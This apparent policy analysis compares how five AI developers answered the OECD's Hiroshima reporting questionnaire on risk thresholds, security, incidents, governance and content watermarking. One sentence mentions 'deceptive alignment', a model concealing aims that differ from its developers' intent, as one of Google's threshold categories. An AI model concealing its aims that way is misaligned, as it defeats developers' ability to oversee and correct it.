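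| Google | Not stated in 1a | Yes | "Routine", no interval | Responsibility and Safety Council | Images, video, audio, text |
| Microsoft | Further review, and a pause if safeguards fall short | Yes | At least yearly | None in 4a; a council and a board committee in 4b | Images |
| Amazon | Safeguards before release | Link only | Link only | Responsible AI Governance team | Images, video, speech |

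### Defining unreasonable risk

Microsoft gave the clearest rule, but it comes after more than 300 words of preamble, including one paragraph that appears twice. The company tracks three capabilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and doing expert work without supervision. It may release a low- or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards, but a high- or critical-risk model needs further review and protection first. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough, it will pause development and deployment until it can, which amounts to a working definition of an unreasonable risk.

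OpenAI has a comparable rule with two levels. A model that scores "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it any further. OpenAI doesn't explain on the form what capabilities would lead to either score. In most of the remaining answer, it lists eight areas of concern, from privacy to use by third parties, and sorts risks into acceptable, in need of mitigation, and unacceptable. It gives no example of a risk in any of those three groups.

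Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Some concern misuse and others deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals that its aims differ from those its developers intended. Google does not list the levels on the form. Amazon promises to put safeguards in place before releasing any model that reaches one of its thresholds, and links to its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the thresholds themselves. The three risk areas appear in Amazon's answer to a different question, 2h.

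None of the four companies described a threshold precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic's linked page had the same weakness, and its content was nearly as good as theirs. But Anthropic later reworded that page, while the text its competitors entered in the form is still there.

### Security and incidents

The differences are larger on question 2g. Microsoft copied out each of the five parts and answered them in turn. It encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, and gives staff only the access they need, when they need it. It reviews its security standards at least once a year, and names the team that looks for insider threats. Its red teams assume the attacker already has an insider's access. The answer also has padding, such as the three principles and six pillars of a company-wide security initiative, from which a reader learns little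 about how Microsoft guards a model.

OpenAI limits access to unreleased weights to people whose roles require it, has a dedicated insider-threat team, and commissions an independent audit at least once a year. A committee of its board oversees the programme. Google numbered its replies to match the question, so the ones that lack detail are easy to identify. It mentions only its rewards for people who report flaws when addressing how it manages vulnerabilities. It describes its security evaluations as "routine" but doesn't say how often they take place. It confirms that it has an insider-threat team.

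Three competitors confirmed that they watch for insider threats, and two said they do some form of review every year. These answers weaken the best excuse for Anthropic giving only a link, which is that openness about security helps thieves.

Amazon, however, was hardly more open than Anthropic on this question. It wrote one sentence about its "well-tested foundation" of security controls and linked to two parts of its framework for the rest. Across its whole report, though, Amazon answered with links much less often than Anthropic did.

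Anthropic's link also left unanswered question 4d, on whether the company records what it does about reported incidents. OpenAI keeps investigation logs, reviews incidents for root causes, and uses the records in audits. Microsoft described a similar process and reported that all of its incident-level events in 2024 involved people trying to get around its security or misuse its products, and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. This can't be checked from the form, but it is one of the few places in these reports where a developer disclosed what had happened rather than what it would do.

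### Who decides

No company gave a complete answer to question 4a, though OpenAI came closest. Before a major launch, a group of senior leaders from across the company reviews the safety tests and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees risk decisions, and in some circumstances a joint board with Microsoft also reviews the launch. OpenAI does not specify those circumstances or say which manager makes the final decision.

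The Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviews early assessments of new capabilities and later test results. Its decisions "inform releases", which leaves unclear whether the council can block one. Amazon describes a central governance team that coordinates policy with other teams in the company, but doesn't mention anyone who approves a model.

Microsoft answered 4a with a history of its principles and policies since 2016. It explained who is in charge in its answer to 4b, the question about staff training. It said that a Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, meets every quarter, and that a board committee receives regular reports. This information is good, but someone comparing answers to 4a would miss it.

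Anthropic could have given the best answer of the five by citing its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which identifies who decided which safeguards the model needed. None of the other four forms is as specific about a decision on a particular model.

No company gave much detail on when it updates its policies, which is the second half of question 4a. OpenAI says it "regularly iterates", Microsoft expects to revise its framework as its understanding improves, and Amazon and Google are no more specific.

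### Marking AI-generated content

Amazon gave the most efficient answer to 5b, going model by model. Nova Reel puts an invisible watermark in every video, Nova Canvas in every image, and Nova Sonic in all its speech. Amazon also attaches Content Credentials, signed data about where a file came from, to images from Canvas and an older model. OpenAI attaches the same kind of data to images and videos and watermarks the audio from its custom voice product. Microsoft watermarks images and attaches this kind of data to them. Microsoft's answer is much longer than Amazon's, but much of it concerns the 2024 elections, including a reporting site for candidates and eight reports on foreign interference.

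Google's answer is the most relevant to Anthropic's. Google had extended SynthID, its watermarking tool, to text from its Gemini app and had released the text version for other developers. On its linked page, Anthropic gave Claude's text-only output as background to its position on watermarks. But Google, a direct competitor, was already watermarking text by April 2025, so text-only output alone could not explain why Anthropic didn't. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since Google calls these techniques "nascent and case-specific", but Anthropic gave none on the form.

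OpenAI also went further than Anthropic in 5a, on telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. It requires developers who build on its platform to make sure chatbots disclose this unless it is obvious from the context. Anthropic mentioned only guidance for such developers.

### Where the links hurt Anthropic

Answering with links sometimes made Anthropic look worse than it was. In question 4h, the OECD asked about international standards for managing AI risk. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing ISO/IEC 42001 for "future alignment", while Google and Microsoft listed products that were already certified. Anthropic also had a certificate, according to its Voluntary Commitments page, but on the form it mentioned only "compliance and security certifications". Anyone comparing only the forms would have ranked Anthropic behind OpenAI on this question, although it was ahead.

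Anthropic chose to write very few answers, but those it wrote compared well with other developers'. It promised a system card or an addendum with each model release. OpenAI "typically" publishes one for releases that extend the frontier or bring new kinds of risk, which leaves it more room to skip a release. Anthropic also gave a schedule for staff training, which Google did not. Microsoft went further than either, reporting that 99% of employees had completed its ethics course, which covers responsible AI, by January 2025.

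### The reviews of the first round

The OECD viewed the reports favourably. Announcing its analysis in September 2025, the OECD (2025) said many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools for studying how models behave. It named Anthropic among the companies covered. In a summary of ten findings, it said the organisations' approaches to identifying risk were as diverse as the concerns, and described a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency".

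The analysis relies on what companies wrote about themselves, which the OECD does not verify, so it is better evidence of what developers are willing to publish than of how they behave. It covers 20 reports, although the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the front page of its portal, says it covers all 25 from the first round. The other five, including Amazon's, came out after the analysis.

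*A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025), an article from MLex, a news service on regulation, was less flattering. It found wide variance among the same 20 reports and attributed part of it to the unstructured form. It also noted how often companies cited European law as an influence on their governance. Microsoft's report, for example, describes changing the company's internal requirements to prepare for the EU's AI Act, while Anthropic's answers contain nothing similar.

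The Brookings review, which drew on 24 reports, found that preparing a report helped companies both internally and in their dealings with outsiders. The framework's flexibility allowed very different organisations to take part, but it also made the reports harder to compare and left filers unsure what they were for and who would read them.

The five reports compared here support that criticism, and Anthropic's links are only part of the reason. Amazon's report mainly covers its Nova models, while Microsoft's describes a company-wide programme. Even if both answered the same question fully, a reader would be comparing one family of models with a corporation's policies. Uncertainty about who will read the reports may also help explain why Anthropic used links. They are reasonable for a specialist who already knows the company's documents, but don't suit a member of the public who has an hour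 to read about several developers.

### The case for answers by link

Developers have made many overlapping promises. On Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, a single passage about its risk policies counts towards the G7 Code and two sets of commitments from Seoul. If Anthropic rewrote that passage for every organisation that asked, it would have to keep several versions consistent. Microsoft made the same complaint more gently in its own report, pointing to "significant overlap in core expectations" among the frameworks that apply to it.

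Microsoft seems to have pasted in text written for another publication, since its answers refer to a "Section 5D" and a "Measurement section" that do not exist in the questionnaire. This may account for much of the report's length. Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have saved themselves the same work in different ways. Microsoft's pasted text is clumsier to read but more useful, because it is on the form, under a date, and the company cannot change it without anyone noticing.

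A second argument comes from the OECD's *Building trust in AI*, a guest post on Anthropic's approach to transparency, which says that frameworks must be flexible because methods for evaluating models soon go out of date, as Anthropic found while revising its RSP. A company can update its own page more often than a yearly form. This is a fair reason to have such a page but a weaker reason to leave the form empty, since a dated report is meant to record what was true at one time.

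The same post also contains the best argument against Anthropic's decision to give 33 of its 39 answers by link. It warns that when companies disclose information in different formats, outsiders cannot compare them effectively, and it welcomes the OECD's questionnaire as a "standardised structure" that begins to solve the problem. That structure only helps if companies put their answers in it, and Anthropic's links send readers back to the company's own format.

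A company can avoid duplication and still give comparable answers, as Amazon often did. In answer to 1a, it stated its rule in two sentences and then named the section of its framework with the details. Anthropic could have done the same for most questions with little effort. Such sentences must contain facts, however, and Amazon's answer to 2g fell short in this respect.

### Version 2.0 and the second round

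The OECD revised the form after feedback from participants and a pilot. According to IT-Online, a South African technology news site, the OECD streamlined it so that organisations throughout the AI industry, especially small and medium-sized businesses, could take part. The stated aim of "comparable information" has not changed.

Participation has risen so far, with the OECD's portal listing 35 reports for 2026 as of 19 November, compared with 25 for all of 2025. Ten of the 35 come from France, which had none the year before. Many of the newcomers are not frontier developers, though, so the reports as a group may become harder to compare even if each one is easier to read. A shorter form also does little by itself to make large developers disclose more. Companies chose not to answer the hardest questions in version 1, and the companies with model weights to protect were not small businesses.

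Anthropic has taken part again, with a second-quarter report that the portal lists under "Anthropic PBC". It is one of 31 reports that the OECD published on 2 October, along with new ones from OpenAI and Microsoft. The OECD plans another analytical review, based on submissions it received by 1 September, and the reporting period given for Anthropic suggests that its report arrived in time to be included.
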